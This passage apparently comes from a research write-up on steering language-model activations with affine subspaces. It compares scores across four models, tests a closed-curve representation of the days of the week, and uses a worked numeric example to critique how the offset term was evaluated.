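If the subspace for animals is good, different random points in it should make the model mention different animals. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 on each of presence of the concept, fluency, following the original instruction, and diversity. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four, so a single low score reduces it sharply. Each test used 30 random points for each of five prompts, and the team repeated it for different subsets of the training values.

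| Way of steering | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Single direction (difference in means) | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder directions | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Affine subspace (from differences between class averages) | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| One of 9,000 local regions, each with its own center | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
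| Random points around the concept's average | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

The affine subspace beat single directions in all four models, though asking the model for the concept worked better in the three larger ones. The local regions did slightly better than the affine subspace in Qwen and worse in the other models. These regions come from a model of general text, so they only roughly test the idea that each kind of text has its own reference point.

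For days of the week, Appapogu and colleagues also fitted a smooth closed curve through the averages for the individual days.

| Way of steering, for days of the week | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 0.55 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| Best affine subspace | 1.72 | 1.81 | 1.84 |
| Curve through all seven days | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.93 |
| Curve with some days missing | 1.64 | 1.69 | 1.84 |

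The curve clearly outperformed the best affine subspace only in Gemma-3-27B, and that advantage disappeared when some days were missing from the curve's training data. For steering, a flat subspace with the right center seems to capture most of what matters about this concept, even though the days lie on a circle.

To measure how much the center contributes, Appapogu and colleagues repeated the affine methods with b set to zero. Scores fell in all four models, and the team concludes that much of the advantage of affine subspaces comes from the offset rather than the directions in L. This is the most direct comparison so far of linear and affine versions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reference point.

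Setting b to zero removes "animal" along with the offset that all activations share. This happens because b also contains whatever distinguishes animals from other subjects, while the directions in L mostly describe differences within the concept, such as those between dogs and cats. The method also moves activations toward s instead of adding s to them, so with b at zero it shrinks the original activation toward the origin.

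Suppose ordinary activations average (10, 0, 0), animals add (0, 3, 0) to that average, and dogs differ from the average animal by (0, 0, 2). The table shows where an ordinary activation ends up if the model moves it halfway toward a random point that represents dogs.

| Choice of b | Point s | Steered activation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0, 2) | (5, 0, 1) |
| Average over general text | (10, 0, 2) | (10, 0, 1) |
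| Average for animals | (10, 3, 2) | (10, 1.5, 1) |

The benchmark compares the first row with the third. Comparing the first two rows would measure the effect of the shared offset, and comparing the last two would measure the value of knowing where the concept lies. Single directions and sparse autoencoder directions also used a b of zero, so part of their disadvantage may come from the pull toward the origin. Researchers usually add such directions to an activation instead, but Appapogu and colleagues report that doing so made the outputs much less diverse.

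The random points around the concept's average were meant to show how well the offset b works without the directions in L. In Gemma-3-1B they scored 1.39, close to the affine subspace's 1.59, but they did badly in the other models. Their fluency scores were 1.80 in Gemma-3-1B, 0.64 in Llama and 0.27 in Qwen, so the random noise probably damaged the text in the last two. That makes it hard to tell whether the average was a poor target or the noise was too disruptive. The evidence that the offset matters more than the directions therefore comes mainly from Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model.

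The missing row would use the average over general text as b. That average could be computed from the benchmark's existing control set of sentences ending in unrelated words, such as "water" and "bread".
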